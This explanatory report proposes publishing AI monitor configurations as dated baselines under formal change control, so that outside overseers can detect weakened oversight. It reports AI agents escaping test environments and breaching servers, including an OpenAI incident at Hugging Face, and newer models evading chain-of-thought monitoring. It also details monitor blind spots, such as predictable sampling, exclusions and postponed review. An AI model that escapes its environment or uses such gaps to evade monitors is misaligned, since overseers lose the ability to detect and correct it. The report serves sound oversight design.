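# Pre-registered AI monitor configurations under formal change control

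## What an AI monitor is, and how its settings can weaken it

An AI monitor is an AI system that reads the activity of another AI system, called the monitored model, and raises alerts about it. Companies that build advanced AI run monitors over their agents, the AI systems that write code, run experiments and use internal tools with little supervision, because agents produce far more activity than people can read. Every monitor has a stated purpose, such as reporting any attempt to get round a security boundary, and a configuration, which is the full set of choices that determine what the monitor sees, how it judges and what happens to its alerts. Whoever controls the configuration can make the monitor much weaker without changing its stated purpose. One proposed remedy is to publish the configuration in advance, as a dated baseline, and to require a logged and dated justification for every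 later change.

### From a session to a human reviewer

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The session consists of the engineer's request, the agent's written reasoning, the commands it runs and their results. Software first checks whether this kind of session is eligible for monitoring. The share of all activity that is eligible is the coverage. The software then determines whether to pass this session to the monitor. The share of eligible activity that the monitor reads is the sampling rate. The monitor, often a language model with its own instructions, receives as much of the session's history as the context limit allows and returns a score for how suspicious the behaviour looks. If the score exceeds a set value, the threshold, the system raises an alert. A person then reads the passage and decides whether the agent misbehaved or the monitor was wrong.

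Some monitors work while the agent is acting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that the company built after its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. When this monitor flags an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Before building it, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews of its evaluations only after the fact, on a sample of transcripts.

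Sampling rates can vary widely within a single company. According to the blog rud.is (2026), which reviewed Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, the company's monitors read all the extended reasoning from common agent software, but 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents. The rate is 0.2% for other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and about 0.02% for everything else. A further stage filters out false alarms and leaves roughly 50 sessions a week for researchers to read by hand.

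### Two principals, one set of controls

A principal is a party that the monitor works for and answers to. The developer is the principal that runs the monitor, pays for it and can change its settings. An outside overseer, such as an auditor, an embedded evaluator or a regulator, is a second principal that relies on the monitor but does not run it. In practice, the monitor answers to an outside overseer when the overseer treats the alerts, or a summary of them, as evidence about what the developer's systems have been doing.

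METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has worked in this position. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, using non-public evidence that included some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring. That monitoring looked for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research, not for misconduct, but METR still relied on Anthropic to run the system and supply the results. More developers will soon face outside oversight. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that SB 315, an Illinois law signed in July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 1, 2028.

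The two principals, the developer and the outside overseer, usually want the same thing, since neither gains when an agent deletes a database. Their interests differ when an alert would delay a release, oblige the developer to report an incident or take up staff time with a false alarm. These burdens fall on the developer when the monitor is too sensitive. The overseer is worse off when the monitor is not sensitive enough, and it cannot change the settings.

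### How the settings combine

A simple formula shows how much the settings matter. For one session in which the monitored model does something seriously wrong:

chance of an alert = coverage × sampling rate × chance that the evidence lies within the context limit × detection rate at the threshold

The last term is the share of such cases that score above the threshold when the monitor has the evidence in front of it.

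A hypothetical monitor covers 99% of activity and reads everything it covers. The evidence fits within the context limit in 90% of cases, and the monitor gives 80% of those cases a score above the threshold. The developer then halves the sampling rate and shortens the context limit, so the evidence fits in only 70% of cases.

| Term | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sampling rate | 1 | 0.5 |
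| Evidence within the context limit | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Detection rate at the threshold | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of an alert | 71% | 28% |

The chance of an alert has fallen by 61%, although the monitor's instructions, threshold and underlying model have not changed. Halving the sampling rate alone would have lowered that chance to 36%, and shortening the context limit alone would have lowered it to 55%. An outside overseer who hears about only one of the two changes will badly misjudge how far the chance has fallen.

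The developer could defend either change as a way to save computing power. A monitor that reads half as many sessions needs roughly half as much, and sampling is common in other fields. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of network security, where teams may log one packet of traffic in every thousand. A shorter context limit has some experimental support. *StepShield* (2026), a study of how early detectors catch agents that go wrong, varied how many earlier steps a language-model judge could see. With five earlier steps, the judge scored 0.59 for timely detection and answered in 710 milliseconds, compared with 0.55 and 850 milliseconds with the whole history. With only the current step, the score fell to 0.52. A developer could therefore cite the experiment in good faith to support a moderate cut in context, but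 not an arbitrarily large one.

There is a limit to what a better model can do for a monitor that sees too little. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studied monitors that had to tell from a single transcript whether an assistant had leaked another customer's data. Xu scored them on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks they blocked and the share of clean replies they approved, and derived a ceiling for it:

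balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the transcripts of leaking runs differ statistically from those of clean runs. It is 1 when the two never overlap and 0 when they are indistinguishable, in which case no monitor, however capable, can do better than chance. Cutting transcripts short can lower TV but cannot raise it, so whoever sets the context limit can lower the best performance any monitor could achieve.

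Real monitors may fall well below that ceiling, which is why the *StepShield* judge could do better with less to read. In Xu's easiest case, where a 20-line program got every answer right, nine language models averaged 60.9%. In another comparison, telling the models what to check raised their mean score from 58.9% to 83.8%. A developer could therefore greatly weaken a monitor by cutting such an instruction from its prompt, even if its official task of detecting leaks stayed the same. Xu's test cases were artificial and the work is a single-author preprint, so the percentages may not carry over to agents doing real work. The ceiling is a mathematical result and does not depend on the test cases.

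Multiplying the terms assumes that each is unaffected by the others and by the way the misconduct happened, which is often untrue. Long sessions are more likely to overflow the context limit and are harder to judge. In *StepShield* the judge's score dropped from 0.71 on sessions of three to eight steps to 0.47 on sessions of 15 to 20. A detection rate that a developer measured on short test cases will therefore overstate the performance of a monitor used mostly on long sessions. Coverage can also mislead, because 99% coverage offers little protection if the monitored model, or a person misusing it, can identify the other 1%. The formula is better suited to comparing two configurations than to predicting how many incidents a monitor will catch.

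It also describes only one session, and misconduct may recur. On the same assumption of independence, the original monitor in the example has a 92% chance of raising at least one alert over two bad sessions. The weakened monitor needs eight bad sessions to reach the same chance. Even that estimate is too optimistic if the monitor misses a certain kind of behaviour every time.

People may also fail to act on an alert. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The rules for dismissing an alert are part of the configuration, just as the threshold is.

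### The same change for different reasons

An outside overseer might learn that a developer cut its monitor's sampling rate from 100% to 50% one day in March. The developer may have been short of computing capacity, or it may have wanted fewer alerts before an audit. The change in the setting and the sessions missed would be the same in either case, so the overseer cannot tell from a single weakening whether the developer meant to escape oversight.

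Three terms distinguish the ways a monitor can be weakened. Economizing is weakening a setting to save money, compute or staff time, with no aim of escaping oversight. Drift is gradual weakening that nobody directs, through many decisions that are each reasonable on their own. Capture is a sustained shift of the monitor towards the developer's interest, to the outside overseer's detriment, that the developer brings about or knowingly keeps. Capture does not have to be planned. A developer might cut a setting to save money, learn later that the cut hides incidents, and leave it in place because it is convenient to have fewer incidents reported.

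Limiting monitoring to save money is probably common. Srikumar and Nguyen contend that engineering budgets, rather than the risk of each deployment, now drive decisions about what to monitor. Their piece is commentary and offers no survey to support the claim. If they are right, "it was too expensive" will usually be an honest explanation for weak monitoring, which also makes it a believable excuse when the real reason is different.

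According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, classifiers that should stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. These classifiers block answers, whereas the monitors discussed here raise alerts, but a gap in coverage leaves conversations unchecked in either case. The dates and number of conversations alone do not show whether the cause was a technical error, an attempt to cut costs or a wish to spare contractors the interruptions. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its own risk report, which is evidence against concealment but does not establish how the gap arose. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports continued tuning of a monitor to reduce interruptions "without weakening the safeguards", a claim that is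 just as hard to check from outside.

### Missing standards and a borrowed remedy

A recent survey suggests that outside overseers have no accepted standard against which to compare a developer's settings. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It uses "monitoring" broadly, for any measurement of an AI system after its release, and lists the lack of trusted guidelines or standards for methods and tools as a gap across the whole field. One workshop participant described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others wanted performance baselines, with "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Those baselines would describe how well the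 deployed system performs, not how its monitor is set, but they also rely on a fixed reference point.

The participants also raised the question of trust, with one asking, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" They did not settle who should do the monitoring or how it differs from an audit. Rao and colleagues worked from notes of anonymous remarks, so their findings are good evidence of what practitioners feel they lack, but don't show how often developers weaken their monitors. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, although many of the techniques they would need are still evolving.

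Rao and colleagues add that useful methods may already exist outside AI, under other names. The remedy discussed here combines two such methods, configuration management and pre-registration. Configuration management is the engineering discipline of recording the approved state of a product, such as an aircraft or a large software system, and controlling every departure from it. Pre-registration is the scientific practice of depositing a dated study plan before the results are in, so that readers can tell a planned analysis from one the researchers chose afterwards. Applied together to a monitor, these methods would require the developer to publish the model version, thresholds, sampling rates and context limits before it knows which alerts they will produce. Under change control, no setting could then change without a request, an assessment, an approval and a record. A developer could still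 cut the sampling rate to save money, but it would have to give that reason at the time, and the outside overseer could compare it with the reasons for earlier cuts.

Both practices are well established in their own fields, but combining them for AI monitors is a proposal that has not been tested as a complete scheme. The closest parallel in Anthropic's account is a temporary, self-imposed freeze on its training environments, which did not cover monitor settings. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to the environments for about a month, wrote a specification that each had to meet, and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before it could return to training. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults.

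## What the published baseline fixes

A developer that publishes only its threshold and sampling rate can still weaken the monitor by changing any setting it left out. The baseline therefore has to cover every choice that affects whether serious misconduct reaches a human reviewer. Each setting needs a measure that an outside overseer can check, and wording that prevents the developer from weakening the monitor while technically complying. The formulations below are proposals, not established practice.

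### How the monitor judges

The baseline should give the exact dated version of the monitor's model and its reasoning effort setting, which governs how much the model works through a problem before it answers. The model's name is not enough, because developers update models without renaming them and many models have adjustable effort. Moving to another model in the same family can make a monitor catch considerably fewer cases. OpenAI built monitors on three of its GPT-5.6 models, and those using Sol caught significantly more cases than those using Terra or Luna, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a news report on a post that the company published on October 29, 2026. OpenAI attributed part of the difference to the monitoring prompt, which it had optimized for Sol, so a developer should register the model and the prompt as a pair. It should also avoid the phrase "or an equivalent model"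 and treat every substitution as a change, including an automatic switch to a cheaper model when servers are busy.

If several monitors read the same session, the baseline must also include the rule for combining their results. Suppose two monitors each catch 80% of bad sessions and their misses are independent. Together they catch 96% if either can raise an alert, but only 64% if both must flag the session.

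Xu's experiments showed that the monitoring prompt, the monitor's written instructions, can matter a great deal. No number captures the prompt's quality, so the developer should register its complete text. The prompt may refer to other files, such as a security policy or a set of worked examples, and a developer could remove material from those files without changing the prompt itself. The baseline should therefore cover everything the monitor receives apart from the session.

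A threshold is a number on the monitor's scale. If nine of ten bad sessions score above 0.6 and four score above 0.8, a threshold of 0.6 catches nine and a threshold of 0.8 catches four. A different model or prompt may give the same sessions lower scores, so an unchanged threshold would catch fewer. The baseline can guard against this by recording both the threshold and the share of a fixed set of sessions that scores above it. It should also list every later filter, such as the false-alarm stage in Anthropic's system, because a developer could tighten one without changing the main threshold.

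### What the monitor reads, and when

A sampling rate means little without a unit, such as sessions or steps. Suppose 90 of 100 sessions have 10 steps each and the other 10 have 300 each. A developer whose monitor reads all the short sessions and none of the long ones can truthfully report a sampling rate of 90%, although the monitor has read only 23% of the steps. The baseline should guarantee every eligible session the same chance of selection, whatever its length, user or cost. If the developer wants different rates for different kinds of work, it should list each rate.

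The baseline should also specify that sessions are selected for review by a random draw that neither the monitored model nor its users can predict or influence. If the software picks every twentieth session, anyone who works out the pattern can avoid review.

Developers can measure the context limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. A lower limit can cut out the evidence, so the baseline should specify which part of a session to drop first. It should also list the kinds of material the monitor receives. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes monitoring this reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Withholding the reasoning could therefore weaken the monitor considerably, even with a generous context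 limit.

When a long-running agent fills its context window, it summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. A monitor that receives only the summary must rely on the monitored model's own account of what it did. The baseline should require the developer to keep the original text and give the monitor access to it.

The timing of reviews determines how long misconduct can continue before anyone has a chance to notice. It can be measured as the longest possible gap, in minutes or actions, between an action and its review. If the monitor runs only when an agent hands control back to the user, an agent that keeps working can postpone review indefinitely. Diario TI reports that the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses of this kind in an earlier version of OpenAI's system, and that OpenAI says it has fixed most of them. Tighter wording would require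 a review at the end of each turn, at every summary, and at least once every 30 minutes.

A developer can raise its monitoring coverage percentage by narrowing the total it measures against. In March 2026 OpenAI was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, according to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a summary that an OpenAI employee posted on the forum LessWrong. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident began during internal cybersecurity evaluations on which OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors, Diario TI reports. The 99.9% figure may well have been accurate, but it did not cover evaluations. A baseline should take its total from a record that the monitoring team does not control, such as the log of all computing jobs. Everything in that record should count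 toward the total unless the baseline excludes it by name, with a reason and an end date.

### Computing power and staff

The compute budget is the computing power that the developer allots to monitoring. It can be expressed as tokens per session or as a share of what the monitored model uses. According to *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, a monitor about as capable as the monitored model adds up to 100% to the cost of running that model. Activation probes, small classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal computations, add almost nothing.

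A developer can cut the budget without appearing to change any other setting. The software may skip sessions when the budget runs out, shorten them, or leave more of the work to the probes. The baseline should therefore set a minimum budget and count any session that the monitor skips or shortens for lack of compute as unread.

Alert routing determines who receives an alert, how quickly, and whether that person can stop the agent. Its main measure is the time between the alert and a human review. An alert that arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday waits 63 hours if nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday. Reviewer hours matter as much as the timetable. If a proper review takes ten minutes, 50 alerts a day require a little over eight hours of work. If alerts double and the staff does not grow, reviewers can keep up only by spending half as long on each one. The statement "a human reviews every alert"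 would still be true, so better wording would set a time limit for opening an alert, a maximum number per reviewer per shift, and rules for dismissing one. Any alert that nobody opens in time should count as a miss.

### Fixed settings and detection floors

A baseline can also commit the developer to a result by setting a detection floor, which is the lowest detection rate it permits on a replay set. A replay set is a fixed collection of recorded cases that the developer can run through the monitor again. If the floor is 80% and the set contains 200 cases of misconduct, the monitor must raise an alert on at least 160 of them.

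OpenAI already tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. It replayed the behaviour from the Hugging Face incident with its current monitors running, and the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after that point. The reconstruction is OpenAI's own, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI also studied the incident before running the test, so the result is only weak evidence that the monitors would catch a new kind of attack. A detection floor would make such tests more informative, because the developer would have to fix the cases and the pass mark in advance.

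Independent evaluators could run the tests. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that evaluators work inside the developer and check its claims about its monitors, such as that they cover every internal deployment and would detect AI agents operating in the company without its authorization. Like a floor, these claims concern what the monitoring achieves.

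Fixed settings are not enough, because a new release of the monitored model can weaken a monitor even if the developer changes none of its registered settings. The chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, includes a warning, apparently from OpenAI, that similar declines in future models would soon leave the company with "significantly reduced confidence" in its current monitoring systems. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

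A floor on the replay score doesn't account for sampling or coverage, because the test feeds every recorded case to the monitor. A developer could cut its sampling rate from 100% to 10% without changing its score. A monitor that flagged every session would also pass while overwhelming reviewers with false alarms, so the baseline also needs a limit on false alarms.

The score also depends on the mix of cases, so a developer that chooses them can determine whether the monitor passes without falsifying anything. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of crude misconduct and 30% of well-hidden misconduct. On a replay set of 160 crude cases and 40 hidden ones, it catches 164, or 82%, and passes a floor of 80%. On a set with 100 of each, the same monitor catches 125, or 62.5%, and fails.

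Separate floors for crude and hidden misconduct would help. The outside overseer could also choose some of the cases and keep them confidential, so that the developer could not tune the monitor to them. The overseer might choose only very hard cases, so the two parties should agree on the mix before either sees a score. They should also allow for chance, because even if the 200 cases were a random sample of real misconduct, a score of 82% would be compatible with a true detection rate between about 76% and 87%.

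Replay sets go out of date because they record how earlier models misbehaved, and newer models may behave differently. The developer can stage new cases, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) warns that test environments one generation of models found realistic may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. A model that recognizes a test may not behave as it would in real work, so recordings of staged tests can be a poor guide to what the monitor will face.

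A baseline therefore needs both fixed settings and a minimum score on the replay test. Fixed settings stop the developer from quietly cutting coverage, sampling or staff, which the replay test does not measure. A minimum score can reveal that an unchanged monitor no longer works well enough, if somebody keeps the test cases current. If the score drops below the minimum and nobody has changed a setting, the baseline should require the developer to make a tightening change, meaning one that raises the chance that serious misconduct reaches a human.

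### OpenAI's two accounts, read as a baseline

OpenAI's 2026 disclosures show how much of a baseline a developer can already publish. The March summary describes a monitor that ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and read the whole conversation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, describes four layers, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how a case moves through them. Activation probes screen the traffic first. A model-based reviewer then reads whatever the probes flag and a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs the events and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive workloads, a final automated stage compares the transcript with network logs and other records before the system alerts a person.

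The table arranges both accounts by setting. The October details come from Diario TI and NDTV Profit, and those on workloads also come from The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The last column lists what is absent from both the March summary and these press reports. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and "frontier training" means training the most capable models by reinforcement learning (trial and reward).

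| Setting | March 2026 | October 29, 2026 | Missing from these accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Layer 0: activation probes; Layer 1: model-based reviewer; Layer 2: investigative agents; Layer 3: automated investigation, for sensitive workloads | Exact version and reasoning effort at each layer; full prompts |
| Threshold | Not given | Probes tuned to catch as many cases as possible, despite false alarms | All numerical thresholds |
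| Sampling | Not given separately from coverage | Everything the probes flag and a random 5% of the rest; frontier training and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to Layer 1 | Unit and method of random selection |
| Context | Full conversation, including reasoning and tool calls | Layer 1: recent conversation, with the context the agent had when it acted; Layer 2: full history | Token limits |
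| Moment of review | Not given | Frontier training and internal Codex: end of each turn and at every summary, with a planned maximum interval of 30 minutes | Review moments for other workloads |
| Workloads covered | 99.9% of internal coding traffic | Models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra: every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment; models above GPT-5.5 Thinking: most workloads; all internal Codex traffic | Complete list of exclusions |
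| Compute budget | Not given | Not given | Minimum budget |
| Alerts and paging hours | Human review of more serious cases within 30 minutes | Typically within 15 minutes where paging is on; frontier training at any hour, other traffic in working hours, internal Codex off | Number of reviewers; rules for dismissal |
| Detection rate | Not given | No figures | Replay set and detection floor |

Diario TI reports that OpenAI's October post gives no numerical detection rates. Without those rates or the thresholds, an outsider can see how OpenAI has arranged its monitors but not how much misconduct they catch.

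A baseline should separately fix settings such as the random 5% sample. The sample adds little to detection. If the probes flag 90% of bad sessions, it raises the share that reaches Layer 1 to only 90.5%. It is mainly useful for finding what the probes miss, and OpenAI uses it because the company is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. If the probes miss 200 bad sessions in a month, a 5% sample will almost certainly include at least one of them, but a 1% sample has a 13% chance of including none, in which case the developer could report in good faith that it had found no misses.

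The paging hours matter as much as the layers. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. If evaluations fall under the rule for other traffic, an alert like the one in the Hugging Face replay could arrive on a Friday evening and wait until Monday, much longer than the 30 hours the replay appeared to give the security team. Some critical alerts can stop a workload without human action, which might contain the damage, so a baseline would need to list those alerts.

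The two accounts also differ in ways that are hard to interpret. In March, a person reviewed the more serious cases from internal coding agents within 30 minutes. In October, paging was off for internal Codex traffic. OpenAI may have loosened its practice, or reviewers may still look at these cases promptly without a page. The March monitor read the full conversation, while the October reviewer at Layer 1 reads the recent part and leaves the full history to Layer 2. The first review may now cover less, or the October account may only describe the same process more precisely. A change log with reasons would settle both questions.

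OpenAI did not promise to keep any of these settings unchanged. The March summary introduces its monitor with the word "today", and the October post describes the system under the heading "Our internal monitoring system today". Such descriptions can be accurate when published and still leave the developer free to change everything afterward.

Later statements can also be hard to reconcile with earlier ones. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI halts a flagged process immediately if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In October, Diario TI reported that OpenAI was still working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. The August report may have described a plan, or a rule for fewer workloads. Three weeks after the October post,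 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the coverage as "most internal and external deployment settings", including all internal deployments that use tools. Readers cannot tell whether the coverage had grown since October or OpenAI had only summarized it differently. A registered baseline would have required OpenAI to give the old value, the new value and the date of any change.

### Publishing without helping anyone evade the monitor

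Publishing a detailed baseline might help people who want to misuse an AI system, or help the monitored model itself. In the comments on *How we monitor internal coding agents*, one reader worried that publishing the specific rate at which OpenAI monitors its models' outputs could help a future model that knows it is being monitored, wants to avoid monitoring and can plan over a long period. The same reader conceded that a sufficiently capable model might assume that a monitor reads everything anyway, in which case publishing the rate would do little harm. A reply from OpenAI's side argued that other companies seemed to be doing worse on monitoring, and that making it an industry norm mattered more on balance.

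The reply gives a reason to accept the risk but does not show that the risk is small. Its size depends on the setting and its value. A model or person hoping to escape notice would find almost no encouragement in a sampling rate of 99.9%, but might find some in a low rate, particularly if one attempt is enough to do the damage. If 5% of sessions are sampled truly at random, a single bad session has a 95% chance of going unread, but if someone needs 14 sessions, the monitor is more likely than not to read at least one. Knowing the rate does not help anyone choose which session to use.

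Exclusions are more sensitive, because someone trying to avoid the monitor could use them to find where it isn't watching. OpenAI has still disclosed some. Diario TI reports that the company's monitoring of outside customers covers tool-using requests made through one of its programming interfaces but not another. The monitor's prompt is also sensitive, because a reader could use it to work out what the monitor is likely to miss.

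Partial publication would keep the most sensitive details confidential. The developer would publish a summary of the workloads covered, sampling rates, review intervals, paging hours and detection floor, and deposit the full text, including the prompts, thresholds and detailed exclusions, with the outside overseer. The developer could also leave very low sampling rates out of the summary if it disclosed there that it had done so.

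The replay set could also be partly public. Outsiders could judge the test's difficulty from the public cases, while keeping the rest confidential would make it harder for the developer to prepare the monitor for the exact questions. OpenAI has released datasets and code from its work on how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, although some of those tests rely on private or restricted data.

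A cryptographic fingerprint would tie the public summary to the confidential text. This is a short string that standard software computes from a file. The same file always produces the same string, changing a single character produces a different one, and with a modern method nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. The process would have four steps:

1. The developer writes the full baseline and adds a long random string to the file.
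2. It computes the fingerprint and publishes it with the date and the summary.
3. It gives the complete file, including the random string, to the outside overseer.
4. The overseer computes the fingerprint independently and confirms that it matches the published one.

The random string prevents someone who knows most of the text from trying every plausible threshold until the fingerprint matches. If the developer later presented an altered file as the original, the overseer would find the mismatch at once. The developer could also release the full text after retiring a baseline, so that anyone could check it against the old fingerprint.

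Until such a release, the public would have to trust the overseer on most of the substance. Outsiders could see that a fingerprint had changed, but not whether the developer had raised a threshold or corrected a spelling mistake. They could not check that the summary fairly represents the full text, that the thresholds are reasonable or that the confidential replay cases are hard enough. Nor could they check whether the developer runs the monitor as registered, because the fingerprint identifies a document, not the software in use.

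## How a change is proposed, tested and approved

Suppose a developer's registered baseline requires its monitor to read every eligible session, and the team that runs the monitor wants to cut the sampling rate to 50%. The team submits a request, which goes through classification, a comparison of the old and new configurations, and a decision. After the release, the team checks whether the effect matches its prediction and reverses the change if it does not.

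These steps come from ordinary computer security, where NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (SP 800-128) sets out a similar sequence. Control CM-3 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, is shorter. Under it, an organization decides which types of change it will control, reviews each proposal for its effect on security and privacy, records the decision and names a group to oversee the process. The numerical limits below are only examples.

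### The request

The team should give the old and new values, the workloads affected, the reason for the cut and the date it will end or come up for renewal. It should also make a prediction that someone can check, such as "the cut will reduce monitoring costs by 45%". "The cut will make monitoring more efficient" is too vague to test.

The request should also cover other ways to save the same amount. Suppose 20% of the developer's sessions involve high-risk work, such as training runs, and these include 70% of the sessions with serious misconduct. If all sessions are of similar length, the monitor could read every high-risk session and 37.5% of the others without reading more than it would in a random half of all sessions. It would then read about 81% of the sessions with serious misconduct instead of 50%. The developer can only estimate where misconduct happens, because the incidents it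 knows about come mostly from places it already watches. Even so, a team that proposes an across-the-board cut should explain why it rejected a targeted one.

### Four classes of change

The class of a change determines how much scrutiny it gets. The four classes here are adapted from computer security, medical devices, nuclear power and EU law. None of the source texts, which come from regulators and standards bodies, was written for monitors of frontier AI models.

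A change authorized in advance stays within limits already set in the baseline. This approach is modeled on the predetermined change control plan, for which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalized guidance for AI-enabled medical devices in December 2024. A manufacturer submits the plan with its device, describing the intended modifications, the protocol for testing and releasing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. The FDA expects the modifications to be specific enough to test. By that standard, a monitoring plan to "adjust sampling as needed" would be too vague.

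The developer can approve a routine change itself, after a written assessment, because the effect is small. The US nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.59 works this way. In the form adopted in 1999, it lets a reactor operator alter its plant without a licence amendment unless the change affects the technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria. These include a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident the operator has already analysed, and the possibility of a different type of accident. The operator keeps its written evaluation and sends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a summary at least every 24 months.

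The criterion about new types of accident is particularly useful for monitors. If a change exempts even 1% of traffic, misconduct in that traffic has no chance of being detected, so the change should count as major however small its average effect.

A major change is one that exceeds the limits for routine changes or alters the monitor's purpose. For such a change, a reactor operator needs a licence amendment from the NRC. The EU's AI Act has a comparable category for high-risk systems, called a substantial modification. Article 3(23), as adopted in 2024, defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes to systems that go on learning after release if the provider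 determined and documented those changes in advance. For most categories of high-risk system, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so a developer that copied the EU rule could reassess a major change without asking any outsider.

An emergency change takes effect before the usual review because waiting would cause serious harm.

| Class | Example for the sampling rate | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
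| Authorized in advance | 95% for up to 48 hours during a server shortage | The baseline already permits it; the developer logs each use |
| Routine | From 100% to 97% | The developer, which notifies the outside overseer |
| Major | From 100% to 50%, or no monitoring of one workload | The developer and the outside overseer |
| Emergency | Any cut that is needed at once to prevent serious harm | A named duty manager, for a fixed period |

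A proposal for banks is closer to AI monitoring. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) suggest that each deployed AI agent carry a tested claim about the limits within which it operates reliably. They distinguish changes that void the claim from those that require partial retesting and those that don't affect it. Weakened controls can void or narrow the claim, and an agent that falls below a minimum safety standard gets no profile, even if its average performance is high. The paper is a working draft, and its scheme certifies the agent rather than the monitor, but the same distinctions would help a developer decide how much of the replay set to rerun.

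Nuclear operators can compare a change with detailed accident analyses, but AI developers do not know how often their agents misbehave unnoticed. Limits on changes to a monitor should therefore be based on the chance of an alert when misconduct occurs, which tests can at least estimate. A developer might treat a change as routine if it lowers that chance by no more than 5% from the previous configuration and no more than 10% from the original baseline.

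The team that wants the change has a reason to choose the lightest class, so someone else should classify it, and the outside overseer should be able to move it to a stricter class. The proposed halving of the sampling rate is clearly a major change, because it would lower the hypothetical monitor's chance of raising an alert from 71% to 36%.

### Comparing the old and new configurations

An enhancement to CM-3 requires organizations to test changes before they finish implementing them. An ordinary replay leaves out the sampling rate, so the developer needs to include the random selection of sessions in the test.

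If the monitor raises an alert on 160 of 200 recorded cases when it reads them all, it should raise about 80 when it reads half. One random draw could easily produce anything from 68 to 92, and a developer that ran several draws could report the best one. The developer should therefore calculate the expected result or average thousands of draws. It should also run the real selection software on ordinary traffic to check whether the software skips long sessions or favours those that take less compute to read.

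A new model or prompt can make a monitor worse at catching some kinds of cases without lowering its total score. Suppose the old and new monitors each catch 160 cases, but the new one misses 20 that the old one caught and catches 20 others instead. If the 20 missed cases are all attempts to steal passwords, the new monitor has a serious weakness that the score doesn't show. The developer should list the cases that changed from caught to missed, and a person should look for a pattern among them.

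### Small changes that accumulate

Comparing each configuration only with the previous one would let the developer weaken the monitor in small steps. If the test allowed a 5% loss each time, twelve successive cuts of 3% would all pass, leaving 69% of the starting level. If the developer also had to stay within 10% of the starting level, the fourth cut would fail because it would leave only 88.5%.

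The comparison with the baseline has to cover the combined effect of the settings. A developer could reduce coverage, sampling, the share of evidence within the context limit and the detection rate by 8% each. Every setting would remain within 10% of its original value, but the overall chance of an alert would fall by 28%.

Comparing a change with the previous configuration still matters. Suppose a better model raises the detection rate from 80% to 90%, and a later change lowers it to 81%. The result is still above the baseline, so a developer that compared it only with the baseline would not notice that it had lost nearly all of the improvement.

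Under 2017 FDA guidance on changes to existing medical devices, a manufacturer deciding whether it needs a new clearance compares the modified device with the version the FDA most recently cleared, and weighs the combined effect of every change since then. Small changes made without a new clearance do not move this reference point. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer must also consider the planned modifications individually and together.

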